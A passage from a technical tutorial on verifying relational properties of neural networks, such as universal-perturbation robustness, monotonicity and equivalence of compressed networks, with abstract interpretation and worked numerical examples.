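# Verifying relational properties across multiple neural networks using abstract interpretation

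## What is a relational property, and what does an abstract interpreter compute?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, usually an infinite one. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Researchers cannot write a complete specification to prove, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), so they prove narrower properties. The most studied is local robustness, which holds for a correctly classified image if the predicted class stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε.

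A relational property is a condition on the outputs of several executions taken together, where an execution is one run of one network on one input. For example, "a bigger house never gets a lower price" compares the prices of two houses, so a single price cannot violate it. Computer scientists call such conditions hyperproperties. Local robustness, by contrast, concerns one execution at a time, because once the image and its class are fixed, each perturbed copy passes or fails on its own. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "hyperproperty" to global robustness, which requires close inputs anywhere in the input space to get close outputs.

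### The general form

A relational property over k executions has two parts. The joint input condition Φ fixes which tuples of k inputs count, and the joint output condition Ψ fixes what the k outputs must satisfy. The property holds if

for all X₁, …, Xₖ: Φ(X₁, …, Xₖ) implies Ψ(N₁(X₁), …, Nₖ(Xₖ)).

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh) states the problem this way for k runs of one network; the version above also lets the networks N₁ to Nₖ differ. A single counterexample, meaning a tuple that satisfies Φ and violates Ψ, refutes the property.

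Φ itself splits in two. Each input Xᵢ has its own region φᵢ, and a cross-execution constraint Φ^δ links the inputs to one another:

Φ = (X₁ ∈ φ₁) and … and (Xₖ ∈ φₖ) and Φ^δ(X₁, …, Xₖ).

The region is usually a box around a known input cᵢ, written ‖Xᵢ − cᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that each coordinate of Xᵢ is within ε of the same coordinate of cᵢ. The cross-execution constraint usually bounds the difference between two inputs in every coordinate, L ≤ Xᵢ − Xⱼ ≤ U, where L and U are constant vectors. Without this constraint, the input specification is k unrelated boxes, the case that ordinary verifiers handle.

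*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) divides relational properties into two families. Input-relational properties concern several related inputs to one network, as in the example of the two houses. Network-relational properties concern one input to several networks, such as a network and its compressed copy. In the notation above, network-relational properties have the cross-execution constraint X₁ = X₂ and different functions N₁ and N₂.

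VNN-LIB, the field's common format for verification queries, has only recently supported this general form. Its first version assumed one network with one input and one output, so anyone with a relational property had to merge the networks into a single model file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that a solver then cannot share bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is no longer the model anyone deploys. Their new version lets a query declare several networks. The keyword "equal-to" marks two declarations as the same model file, which suits monotonicity and global robustness. "Isomorphic-to" marks two networks with the same graph and different weights, which suits comparing a network before and after retraining or quantisation (storing the weights in a coarser number format). The user writes Φ and the negation of Ψ, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" proves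 the property.

### Five properties written out

A useful quantity for classifiers is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A negative margin means that the network misclassifies the input.

- Robustness against a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which is one perturbation δ that an attacker adds to all k inputs. Φ: ‖Xᵢ − cᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i, and Xᵢ − Xⱼ = cᵢ − cⱼ for every pair. Ψ: for at least one i, every margin of N(Xᵢ) is ≥ 0.
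- Worst-case UAP accuracy, which is a number: (1/k) times the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of the count of inputs cᵢ + δ that N classifies correctly. UAP robustness is the statement that this number is at least 1/k.
- Monotonicity in feature j, for a network with one numerical output. Φ: X₁ and X₂ agree in every feature except j, where X₁ is at least as large as X₂. Ψ: N(X₁) − N(X₂) ≥ 0.
- Individual fairness with respect to a sensitive feature s. Φ: X₁ and X₂ agree in every feature except s. Ψ: N(X₁) and N(X₂) have the same highest-scoring class.
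- Equivalence of two networks on a region φ, up to a tolerance τ. Φ: X₁ = X₂ and X₁ ∈ φ. Ψ: ‖N₁(X₁) − N₂(X₂)‖∞ ≤ τ. A weaker version demands only the same predicted class.

Rearranging the equality in the UAP condition gives Xᵢ − cᵢ = Xⱼ − cⱼ, which means that all inputs are shifted by the same perturbation δ. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a shared perturbation is the more realistic threat, since an attacker who tailors a perturbation to each input must know each input in advance.

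For no single perturbation to cause all k images to be misclassified, at least one image must be classified correctly under each δ, so the k clauses must be joined with "or". *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) uses "or" in the derivation of its method but "and" in the formal encoding in its appendix. With "and", every image would have to be classified correctly under every δ in the box. This amounts to k separate local robustness problems, so requiring the images to share a perturbation would make no difference.

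When a relational property joins conditions with "or", verifying each execution separately can fail to prove it, however exact each analysis is. Suppose that perturbation δ₁ fools the network on image 1 and δ₂ fools it on image 2, but no single δ fools it on both. The relational property is true, because under every δ the network classifies image 1 or image 2 correctly. A verifier that treats the images one at a time correctly finds both vulnerable, but it cannot determine whether a common perturbation exists. Banerjee and Singh use this case to explain why a verifier must track dependencies between executions.

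Worst-case accuracy is the more useful figure in practice, because a perturbation that makes the network misclassify 80 percent of a set is a threat even if the rest are classified correctly. If the k images show binary digits, k minus the minimum number classified correctly is also the largest possible Hamming distance (the number of positions that differ) between the true string and the string the network predicts.

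### ReLU networks and abstract elements

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates between affine and ReLU steps. An affine step computes z = Wh + b, where h is the vector from the previous layer and W and b are the weights and biases learned in training. A ReLU step replaces each coordinate z_i of z with max(0, z_i). A final affine step produces the outputs, which in a classifier are one score per class. The network has no loops, so it is a straight-line program.

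The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the input to a ReLU stays positive over the whole region, the ReLU outputs it unchanged, and if the input stays negative, the output is 0. The neuron is linear over the region in both cases. A ReLU is unstable when zero lies strictly inside its input range, because then both cases occur. With n unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and Singh and colleagues note that exact robustness verification for such networks is NP-complete. Relational properties increase the number of combinations. Banerjee and Singh point out that encoding k executions exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints and restricts some variables to integers, needs in the worst case on the order of k integer variables for each ReLU, and that solving time grows exponentially with the number of integer variables.

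Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary programs, avoids the case split by computing with sets in place of points. It has three ingredients:

- An abstract element D is a finite description of a set of points, for example a list with one interval per neuron.
- The concretisation γ(D) is the set of all points that fit the description.
- An abstract transformer T, for an operation f such as one layer, turns a description of the inputs of f into a description of its outputs.

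The transformer is sound if, for every D,

f(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)).

Soundness means that applying the real layer to any point that fits the old description gives a point that fits the new one. The new description may also cover points that no input produces.

One-layer soundness carries over to the whole network by induction. Let S₀ be the true input set, choose D₀ with S₀ ⊆ γ(D₀), and write Sᵢ = fᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁) and Dᵢ = Tᵢ(Dᵢ₋₁) for layers i = 1 to L. Suppose that Sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ γ(Dᵢ₋₁). Applying fᵢ to both sides keeps the inclusion, and the soundness of Tᵢ supplies the next one:

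Sᵢ = fᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁) ⊆ fᵢ(γ(Dᵢ₋₁)) ⊆ γ(Tᵢ(Dᵢ₋₁)) = γ(Dᵢ).

After the last layer, γ(D_L) contains every output the network can produce on S₀. If everything in γ(D_L) satisfies the output condition, so does every real output, which proves the property. For a relational property, the same argument applies to the product network, which consists of the k copies placed side by side.

### One unstable ReLU, three ways

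Singh and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, here p and q, and computes

a = p + q, b = p − q, r = max(0, a), s = max(0, b),

o₀ = r + s + 0.5, o₁ = 2r − s − 1.

The reference input is (0.3, 0.4), which the network puts in class 0 because o₀ is larger than o₁. Each coordinate may change by up to 0.3, so p ranges over [0, 0.6] and q over [0.1, 0.7]. The property to prove is that o₀ > o₁ on the whole square. This is local robustness, which involves only one execution. Relational methods run this kind of analysis on each execution they compare.

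With intervals, also known as the Box domain, adding and subtracting the input ranges gives a ∈ [0.1, 1.3] and b ∈ [−0.7, 0.5]. Since a is always positive, r = a. The second ReLU is unstable because b can be negative or positive. The interval transformer applies the ReLU to both end points of b's range, which gives s ∈ [0, 0.5]. The last layer then yields o₀ ∈ [0.6, 2.3] and o₁ ∈ [−1.3, 1.6]. These ranges overlap, so comparing them does not show which output is larger.

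A zonotope keeps track of where each value came from. It writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each free to range over [−1, 1]. The inputs become p = 0.3 + 0.3ε₁ and q = 0.4 + 0.3ε₂. Affine steps are then exact:

a = 0.7 + 0.3ε₁ + 0.3ε₂,

b = −0.1 + 0.3ε₁ − 0.3ε₂.

Both expressions contain the same ε₁ and ε₂, and this is how the zonotope records that a and b depend on the same inputs. The unstable ReLU needs an approximation, and the standard one is the relaxation in an analyser named DeepZ. For an input range [l, u] it encloses the bent ReLU graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). Here the slope is 0.5/1.2 = 5/12. The lower line passes through the origin, the upper one lies 3.5/12 ≈ 0.292 above it, and a fresh noise symbol ε₃ covers the gap:

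s = (5/12)·b + (1.75/12)·(1 + ε₃) ≈ 0.104 + 0.125ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ + 0.146ε₃.

The analysis can now subtract one output from the other before computing any ranges. Substituting for r and s in o₀ − o₁ = 1.5 − r + 2s gives about 1.008 − 0.05ε₁ − 0.55ε₂ + 0.292ε₃. The minimum of this expression over the noise symbols is about 0.117, which is positive, so the network is robust on the whole square.

DeepPoly, which is essentially the same domain as one named CROWN, gives each neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, along with an interval. For the unstable ReLU the upper bound is the line through the two end points of the graph, s ≤ (5/12)·b + 3.5/12. The lower bound is a choice between s ≥ 0 and s ≥ b, both of which are true. The usual rule picks whichever encloses the smaller area, here s ≥ 0. To bound an output, the analyser substitutes these inequalities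 backwards, layer by layer, until only inputs remain:

o₀ − o₁ = 1.5 − r + 2s ≥ 1.5 − r = 1.5 − p − q ≥ 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.2.

This bound happens to be exact, since the network produces a difference of 0.2 at p = 0.6 and q = 0.7. The other lower line gives 1.5 − (p + q) + 2(p − q) = 1.5 + p − 3q, which falls to −0.6 at p = 0 and q = 0.7, so the proof fails.

| Treatment of the unstable ReLU | Enclosed area in the (b, s) plane | Lower bound on o₀ − o₁ |
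| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals, output ranges compared | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 0.35 | 0.117 |
| DeepPoly with s ≥ 0 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| DeepPoly with s ≥ b | 0.42 | −0.6 |

The table is not a general ranking of the domains. Intervals lose precision only at the last step here. If the difference is written as 1.5 − r + 2s before taking intervals of r and s, they give a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2, which is better than the zonotope's. The zonotope is also looser than the interval on s alone, because its formula allows values down to −0.292, while a ReLU never outputs a negative number. But the zonotope and DeepPoly both give a tighter upper bound on o₀, 2.05 compared with 2.3 for intervals, because part of the dependence on q cancels between r and s. The true maximum is 1.8. In general, neither of these two richer domains contains the other, though Singh and colleagues report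 that DeepPoly is often more precise in practice.

Richer domains take more computation. Propagating an interval through a ReLU takes constant time, while propagating a zonotope takes time proportional to its number of noise symbols. For each neuron it bounds, DeepPoly's backward substitution takes time that grows quadratically with layer width and linearly with depth.

### Why a true property can stay unproved

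The network above is robust on the whole square, but the analyses in two of the four rows fail to prove it. Both are sound, but they include points that no execution produces. When the intervals for o₀ and o₁ overlap, the box contains an apparent counterexample, o₀ = 0.6 with o₁ = 1.6. No execution produces this pair, because the first value requires r = 0.1 and the second requires r = 1.3, but the box does not retain the information needed to rule it out.

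A negative bound from a sound analysis means only that γ(D_L) contains at least one violating point, which may or may not be real. Fukuda and colleagues describe the usual check, which is to run the network on the suspicious inputs and see whether the outputs break the condition. If they do, the property is false. Otherwise it was a false alarm, and the verifier has to return "unknown" unless it can find a real violation or a tighter bound. An analysis that sometimes returns "unknown" on a true property is incomplete. The fewer impossible points an analysis adds, the more precise it is and the more true properties it can prove.

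Shrinking the input region often helps. With a perturbation of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the plain intervals become o₀ ∈ [1.0, 1.5] and o₁ ∈ [−0.1, 0.8], which do not overlap, even though the second ReLU is still unstable.

A more precise transformer also helps, but a best one may not exist. The best sound transformer for an operation is the one whose output always lies inside every other sound transformer's output. Zonotopes have no best transformer for an unstable ReLU, since the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope. Even where best transformers exist, as they do for intervals, applying one after another need not give the best result for the combined operation. For example, the best intervals for a and b together still allow a = 1.3 with b = 0.5, which would need p = 0.9. Each layer introduces small losses of precision like this one, and later layers can enlarge them.

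### Two uses of the word "relational"

The literature uses "relational" in two senses, sometimes within the same work. In the older sense, from program analysis, a relational abstract domain records links between variables inside one analysis. Zonotopes record these links through shared noise symbols and DeepPoly through linear bounds, while intervals record none. Octagons, a classical relational domain that bounds sums and differences of pairs of variables, have not proved useful for neural networks. Singh and colleagues explain that octagons handle affine steps no more precisely than intervals do and require more computation.

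A relational property, by contrast, links different executions. The two senses of "relational" are independent. When discussing UAPs, Singh and colleagues class DeepPoly as a non-relational verifier because it analyses one execution at a time, even though it tracks relations between neurons throughout a network. If a zonotope analysis is run separately on two perturbed images, each run relates its own a to its own b through its own ε₁ and ε₂. Nothing connects the ε₁ of the first run to the ε₁ of the second, even if an attacker has added the same δ to both images.

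## What does the joint region lose, and what do shared inputs recover?

The simplest way to verify a relational property is to run an existing abstract interpreter on each of the k executions separately and take the cross product of the k output regions. Each region contains every output that its own execution can produce, so this joint region is sound: it covers every tuple of outputs that the executions can produce together. It also covers tuples produced when image 1 and image 2 receive different perturbations, because it is built without the cross-execution constraint. Two short proofs show how much precision this loses.

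### Two limits of the cross product

Let Pᵢ be the output region for execution i, and Cᵢ the set of correct outputs for it. Let Ψ be the property that at least one execution is correct, as in UAP robustness. The product P₁ × … × Pₖ then proves Ψ only if some Pᵢ lies entirely inside Cᵢ, which means the analysis has already proved image i robust on its own.

To see why, suppose that no Pᵢ lies inside Cᵢ. Each Pᵢ then contains a wrong output yᵢ. The product of the Pᵢ contains every combination of their members, so it contains (y₁, …, yₖ), where every execution is wrong. This tuple violates Ψ, so the proof fails.

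For UAP robustness, the joint region therefore adds nothing to k separate local robustness checks. The same holds for worst-case UAP accuracy, where the best lower bound from the product is the fraction of images that the analysis proves robust individually.

The other limit concerns differences. Suppose that two executions have scalar outputs with ranges y₁ ∈ [α₁, β₁] and y₂ ∈ [α₂, β₂]. The product contains the pairs (α₁, β₂) and (β₁, α₂), so the range it gives for the difference is

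y₁ − y₂ ∈ [α₁ − β₂, β₁ − α₂].

The width of this interval is (β₁ − α₁) + (β₂ − α₂), the sum of the two separate widths, and does not depend on the distance between the inputs. Even if both executions run the same network on the same input, so that the true difference is always 0, the product allows any difference from −(β − α) to β − α.

This rules out monotonicity proofs in the usual setup. Banerjee and colleagues let both inputs vary over the same interval around a reference point, so both outputs have the same range [α, β], and the lower bound on y₁ − y₂ is α − β, which is negative unless the range is a single point. Equivalence of two networks can still be proved, but only if the tolerance τ is at least half the sum of the widths of the two output ranges.

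### Why better analysis of each copy cannot repair this

Running a more precise analyser on each copy does not help here, because neither proof depends on how the analyser computed P₁ to Pₖ. Both hold even if every Pᵢ is exactly the set of outputs that execution i can produce.

A small network from Banerjee and colleagues, the running example from here on, makes this concrete. It has two hidden neurons, with inputs u = x₁ − x₂ and v = −2x₁ + x₂ before the ReLU, and outputs o₁ = ReLU(u) − ReLU(v) and o₂ = −o₁. Image 1 is (14, 11) with correct class 1, and image 2 is (11, 14) with correct class 2. An attacker adds the same δ = (d, e) to both, with d and e between −6 and 6. Using subscripts for the execution,

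u₁ = 3 + d − e, v₁ = −17 − 2d + e,

u₂ = −3 + d − e, v₂ = −8 − 2d + e,

and the two margins are

m₁ = 2·ReLU(u₁) − 2·ReLU(v₁), m₂ = 2·ReLU(v₂) − 2·ReLU(u₂).

The exact minimum of m₁ is −2. It cannot be lower because v₁ is at most −17 + 12 + 6 = 1, and m₁ equals −2 at δ = (−6, 6), where u₁ = −9. The exact minimum of m₂ is −18. It cannot be lower because u₂ is at most −3 + 12 = 9, and m₂ equals −18 at δ = (6, −6), where v₂ = −26. Both minima are negative, so each image has a perturbation that makes the network misclassify it.

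No single perturbation (d, e) makes both m₁ and m₂ negative. A negative m₁ requires v₁ > 0, which means e > 17 + 2d. Inside the box, this forces d < −5.5 and e > 5. A negative m₂ requires u₂ > 0, which means d > e + 3. With e > 5, d would have to exceed 8, which contradicts d < −5.5. The property therefore holds, but the cross product of the two exact output sets still pairs the first image's failure at (−6, 6) with the second image's failure at (6, −6).

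At least one image is classified correctly exactly when the larger of the margins m₁ and m₂ is at least 0. We can therefore compare methods by their lower bounds on the larger margin, and a bound of 0 or more proves the property. The true minimum is 0, so the property holds only because a tie counts as correct. The minimum occurs, for example, at δ = (0, 3), where none of the four ReLU inputs is positive and both margins are 0.

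With exact sets, the cross product gives max(−2, −18) = −2. With DeepZ it gives −13.25, because DeepZ's lower bounds on the two margins are −13.25 and −32.44. (Banerjee and colleagues print −31.44 for the second, but their coefficients give −32.44.) Better analysis of the copies can raise the cross product's result from −13.25 to at most −2.

### Keeping the margins as functions of the perturbation

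Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, locate the loss in the last step of the usual analysis. Verifiers such as DeepPoly and CROWN already compute a linear lower bound on each margin in terms of the input. They then replace this function with its minimum over the box, separately for each image, and so each image gets its own worst perturbation. The remedy is to keep the function:

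mᵢⱼ(δ) ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ whenever ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here mᵢⱼ is the margin of image i against rival class j, and aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are constants from the analysis. Zeng and colleagues obtain these constants with the existing tool auto_LiRPA, treating δ as the uncertain input and each image as a constant. All the bounds are now functions of the same δ, so an optimiser can search for one δ that makes many of them negative together. Banerjee and colleagues call this the input-output formulation because it relates the outputs directly to the inputs.

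Banerjee and colleagues apply it to the running example with bounds from DeepZ. Writing ε₁ = d/6 and ε₂ = e/6, and ε₃ to ε₆ for the fresh noise symbols of the four ReLUs, the margins are

m₁ = 9.347 + 8.167ε₁ − 7.833ε₂ + 5.625ε₃ − 0.972ε₄,

m₂ = −0.597 − 11.167ε₁ + 7.833ε₂ − 5.625ε₅ + 7.222ε₆.

Setting each of the fresh symbols ε₃ to ε₆ to its worst value leaves two linear bounds in d and e:

m₁ ≥ 2.75 + 1.361d − 1.306e,

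m₂ ≥ −13.444 − 1.861d + 1.306e.

Minimising each bound over its own d and e would give −13.25 and −32.44, the same values as the product. Minimising the larger of the two over a common d and e gives a tighter bound. Along the edge e = 6, the bounds become −5.083 + 1.361d and −5.611 − 1.861d. The first rises with d and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they cross, at d ≈ −0.164, where both equal −5.306.

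No other point in the box gives a lower value. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. With weights of 0.578 and 0.422, d cancels and the average is −4.091 − 0.203e. Since e is at most 6, the average is never below −5.306.

The method is sound because a perturbation that made both real margins negative would also make both lower bounds negative, so a minimum of 0 or more rules out any such perturbation. Here the minimum is −5.306, so the proof fails. Running the network at (−0.164, 6) shows that this point is a false alarm, because all four ReLU inputs are negative there and both real margins are therefore 0.

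With two images and two classes, the search is a linear program. The general problem needs integer variables because it minimises the number of correct images, and an image counts as correct only if its margin against every rival class is positive. Zeng and colleagues use two kinds of 0/1 variable: qᵢ records whether image i is certifiably correct under δ, and sᵢⱼ marks the rival class with the lowest bound. Constraints with a large constant force qᵢ to 1 whenever that lowest bound is positive. The minimum of the average qᵢ is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

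For n images and K classes, this makes n·K integer variables, or 1,000 for 100 images and ten digit classes. Unlike in an exact encoding, this number does not grow with the size of the network. Zeng and colleagues require strictly positive margins, unlike the running example, so under their convention the tie at (0, 3) would count as two errors and the example's property would be false.

### How much the shared perturbation gains in practice

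Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and two residual networks for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They compared it with auto_LiRPA applied to each image separately. The figures are averages over three runs, each using 100 random images. The table lists some of the certified rates, which are proved lower bounds on accuracy under the worst shared perturbation.

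| Network and training | ε | Each image separately (%) | Shared perturbation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST Conv-small, standard | 4/255 | 94.00 | 95.00 |
| MNIST Conv-small, standard | 8/255 | 52.33 | 63.33 |
| MNIST Conv-4-layer, standard | 6/255 | 69.00 | 78.67 |
| MNIST Conv-4-layer, adversarial | 16/255 | 96.67 | 97.00 |
| MNIST Conv-4-layer, adversarial | 32/255 | 54.33 | 67.00 |
| MNIST Conv-big, standard | 4/255 | 41.67 | 45.33 |
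| MNIST Conv-big, standard | 8/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-2B, adversarial | 3/255 | 28.67 | 33.00 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-4B, adversarial | 1/255 | 51.00 | 54.67 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-4B, adversarial | 3/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Across all 19 settings in the paper, the gain ranges from 0 to 12.67 percentage points and is largest at intermediate ε. At small ε, the separate analysis already proves most images robust, leaving little room for improvement. At large ε on the bigger networks, the linear bounds are so loose that a single perturbation makes all of them non-positive, so requiring the perturbation to be shared recovers nothing. The spread between runs is often several points, but this reflects the choice of images. If both methods start from the same linear bounds, the shared version cannot do worse on a given set.

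The researchers ran three published UAP attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST networks. Accuracy under attack always stayed above the certified rate, as soundness requires. They also planted a backdoor in a network by training it, as an attacker would, to respond to a fixed trigger pattern of size 5/255. The poisoned network's certified rate dropped sharply before ε reached that size, while a clean copy showed no such drop.

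How far the certified rate lies below the truth is harder to say. In a comparison of defences at ε = 16/255, the network with standard training had a certified rate of 0.33 percent, yet the strongest of the three attacks left its accuracy at 98.62 percent. The true worst case could be almost anywhere between. For a network trained to have tight interval bounds, the two figures were 95.66 and 98.59 percent, which suggests that much of the gap comes from loose bounds and not from real vulnerability. (The paper labels these networks ResNet-4B on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracies near 99 percent after adversarial training would be remarkable for that dataset, so the label may be a mistake.)

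A certificate for 100 images covers only those images, while a universal perturbation is meant to work on images that nobody has tested. Zeng and colleagues therefore prove a statistical extension. If the n images are a random sample, then with probability at least 1 − ξ the network's accuracy on the whole population, under every perturbation in the box, is at least the certified rate minus t, where t solves

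(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ).

The argument relies only on the perturbation that is worst for the population. The solver's minimum cannot exceed the certified rate at that perturbation, which is an ordinary sample average because the perturbation is fixed. For ξ = 0.1, the deduction t is about 11.5 percentage points with 100 images and 3.5 with 1,000.

For the Conv-4-layer network with standard training at ε = 6/255, 1,000 images gave a population bound of 84.73 percent with 90 percent confidence. Adding the deduction back implies a certified rate of about 88 percent on those images, compared with 78.67 percent on sets of 100. A rise is expected, because a single perturbation can be fitted more closely to 100 images than to 1,000.

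### What happens to the link at a ReLU

Zonotopes can also describe the same repair. The looseness comes from giving each execution its own input symbols, so the analyser gives both the same two, ε₁ and ε₂. Image 1 becomes (14 + 6ε₁, 11 + 6ε₂) and image 2 becomes (11 + 6ε₁, 14 + 6ε₂). This is sound because every permitted pair of inputs corresponds to one choice of ε₁ and ε₂. The joint output region is then a single zonotope instead of a cross product.

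Affine steps preserve the link between the two executions. The first hidden neuron has input u₁ = 3 + 6ε₁ − 6ε₂ in one execution and u₂ = −3 + 6ε₁ − 6ε₂ in the other. Subtracting u₂ from u₁ cancels both symbols and leaves exactly 6. If each execution had its own symbols, the difference would range over [−18, 30], an interval of width 48, because the widths of u₁ and u₂ (24 each) would add.

The ReLU weakens the link. DeepZ fits its relaxation to each execution's own input range, which is [−9, 15] for u₁ and [−15, 9] for u₂, and the results are

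ReLU(u₁) = 4.6875 + 3.75ε₁ − 3.75ε₂ + 2.8125ε₃,

ReLU(u₂) = 1.6875 + 2.25ε₁ − 2.25ε₂ + 2.8125ε₅.

The difference is now 3 + 1.5ε₁ − 1.5ε₂ + 2.8125ε₃ − 2.8125ε₅, with range [−5.625, 11.625]. Separate input symbols would give [−14.625, 20.625], so sharing them still narrows the range considerably, but the true range is only [0, 6]. Part of the loss arises because the slopes differ between the two executions (0.625 and 0.375), so the shared symbols don't cancel. The larger part comes from the fresh symbols ε₃ and ε₅, which contribute 5.625 of the range's 8.625 half-width.

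Reusing ε₃ in the second execution would remove that part but would be unsound. At δ = (3, −3), the true ReLU outputs are 9 and 3, which require ε₃ = 0.2 and ε₅ ≈ −0.33. Each fresh symbol represents an output's position within the gap of its own relaxation, and that position generally differs between two executions.

The shared zonotope gives the same −5.306 as the input-output formulation. No fresh symbol appears in both margins, so each symbol can take the worst value for its own margin without affecting the other. In a deeper network, every unstable ReLU adds another fresh symbol per execution.

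### Linear constraints at every layer

Banerjee and colleagues next replace the single linear bound per margin with a program that has a variable for every neuron in every execution. Affine steps become equations. Each unstable ReLU, with input z in [l, h] and output r, gets the triangle relaxation:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ h·(z − l)/(h − l).

These three inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over [l, h]. This triangle keeps both of the lower lines that DeepPoly chooses between. The shared perturbation still enters only at the input, through the equations that fix the difference between the two images. But the number of variables now grows with the number of neurons times the number of executions. These variables are continuous, and any integer variables only encode Ψ.

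For the running example the program is small enough to solve by hand. Once d and e are fixed, the two executions have no constraint in common, so each margin can sink to its own lowest permitted value. For m₁ this means ReLU(u₁) on the lower edge of its triangle and ReLU(v₁) on the upper edge, (v₁ + 35)/36. For m₂ it means ReLU(v₂) on the lower edge and ReLU(u₂) on the upper edge, 3(u₂ + 15)/8. The lowest values are

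g₁ = 2·max(0, 3 + d − e) − 1 + d/9 − e/18,

g₂ = 2·max(0, −8 − 2d + e) − 9 − 0.75d + 0.75e.

The larger of g₁ and g₂ is smallest on the edge d = −6. There, for e between −3 and 6, g₁ equals −1.667 − e/18 and g₂ equals 3.5 + 2.75e. They cross at e ≈ −1.84, where both are about −1.564. A weighted average again shows that no point gives a lower value. Replacing the first maximum with 0 and the second with −8 − 2d + e can only lower g₁ and g₂. Weighting the resulting expressions by 99/101 and 2/101 then cancels e and leaves (−149 + 1.5d)/101, which is at least −158/101 ≈ −1.564 because d ≥ −6.

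This beats −2, the most that any cross product can achieve on this example, even with an exact analysis of each copy. The improvement over −5.306 comes from the relaxation of the individual ReLUs. The input-output formulation bounds each margin by one linear function of δ, while the triangles allow a piecewise linear bound. Banerjee and colleagues instead credit linear relationships that the layerwise program preserves across executions, such as u₁ − u₂ = 6, but that explanation does not quite fit the example, because the shared zonotope contains the same equation.

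When the input-output formulation uses DeepPoly's bounds, the choice of a single linear lower bound can change its value substantially. DeepPoly's usual area rule selects ReLU(u₁) ≥ u₁, which gives a value of about −5.35. Selecting ReLU(u₁) ≥ 0 instead raises it to about −1.86. The triangle program includes both lower bounds, so its value is at least as good as the value from either choice.

The bound is still negative, so the property remains unproved. At (−6, −1.84) the real margins are 0 and about 4.32, and the network comfortably classifies image 2 correctly. The program reaches −1.564 there by setting ReLU(u₂) to 2.94 and ReLU(v₁) to 0.78, although both are actually 0.

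No pair of real executions can produce this solution. Since u₁ always exceeds u₂ by 6 and a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, ReLU(u₁) can never be smaller than ReLU(u₂), but the solution has ReLU(u₁) = 0 and ReLU(u₂) = 2.94. The program allows this because each triangle constrains a neuron in only one execution, so no constraint makes the outputs keep the order of the inputs. Excluding this point requires a constraint on the difference between the two ReLU outputs. Since v₂ always exceeds v₁ by 9, ReLU(v₂) can never be smaller than ReLU(v₁) either. Adding both constraints proves the property, because they make m₁ + m₂ at least 0, so the larger margin cannot be negative.

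## How are two networks with different weights compared?

Before deploying a trained network, engineers often prune it, removing weights or whole neurons, or quantise it. They may then retrain it to recover some of the lost accuracy. A test set can show that the new network is as accurate as the old one, but the two may still disagree on many inputs.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls agreement within the tolerance τ "ε-equivalence" and agreement on the predicted class "Top-1 equivalence". Neither property implies the other. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 but select different classes, while (10, 0) and (100, 0) differ by 90 but select the same class. For ReLU networks, finding a counterexample to either property is NP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved this for Top-1 equivalence.

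### The affine step with unequal weights

Difference tracking bounds the difference between the values of matching neurons in the two networks, layer by layer. Both networks receive the same input, so this difference is zero before the first layer. At some later layer, let x₁ and x₂ be the vectors that enter it in networks N₁ and N₂. The affine step produces y₁ = W₁x₁ + b₁ in one network and y₂ = W₂x₂ + b₂ in the other. Subtracting y₂ from y₁, then adding and subtracting W₁x₂, gives

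y₁ − y₂ = W₁x₁ − W₁x₂ + W₁x₂ − W₂x₂ + b₁ − b₂

= W₁(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)x₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The second is the difference this layer adds because its weights changed, and it depends on x₂. A weight change of 0.1 shifts the result by 0.01 if the incoming value is 0.1, and by 10 if it is 100. The analysis therefore needs bounds on the values in N₂ as well as on the differences. When both executions run the same network, the second and third terms are zero, so this step needs bounds only on the differences.

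A small case shows how much the second term matters. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, use the hidden layer below in an example where p lies in [4, 6] and q in [1, 5]. Rounding the original weights to whole numbers gives the compressed network. With a simple output layer added, the original network N₁ computes

u₁ = 1.9p − 2.1q, v₁ = 1.1p + q, o₁ = 0.9·ReLU(u₁) − 1.1·ReLU(v₁),

and the compressed network N₂ computes

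u₂ = 2p − 2q, v₂ = p + q, o₂ = ReLU(u₂) − ReLU(v₂).

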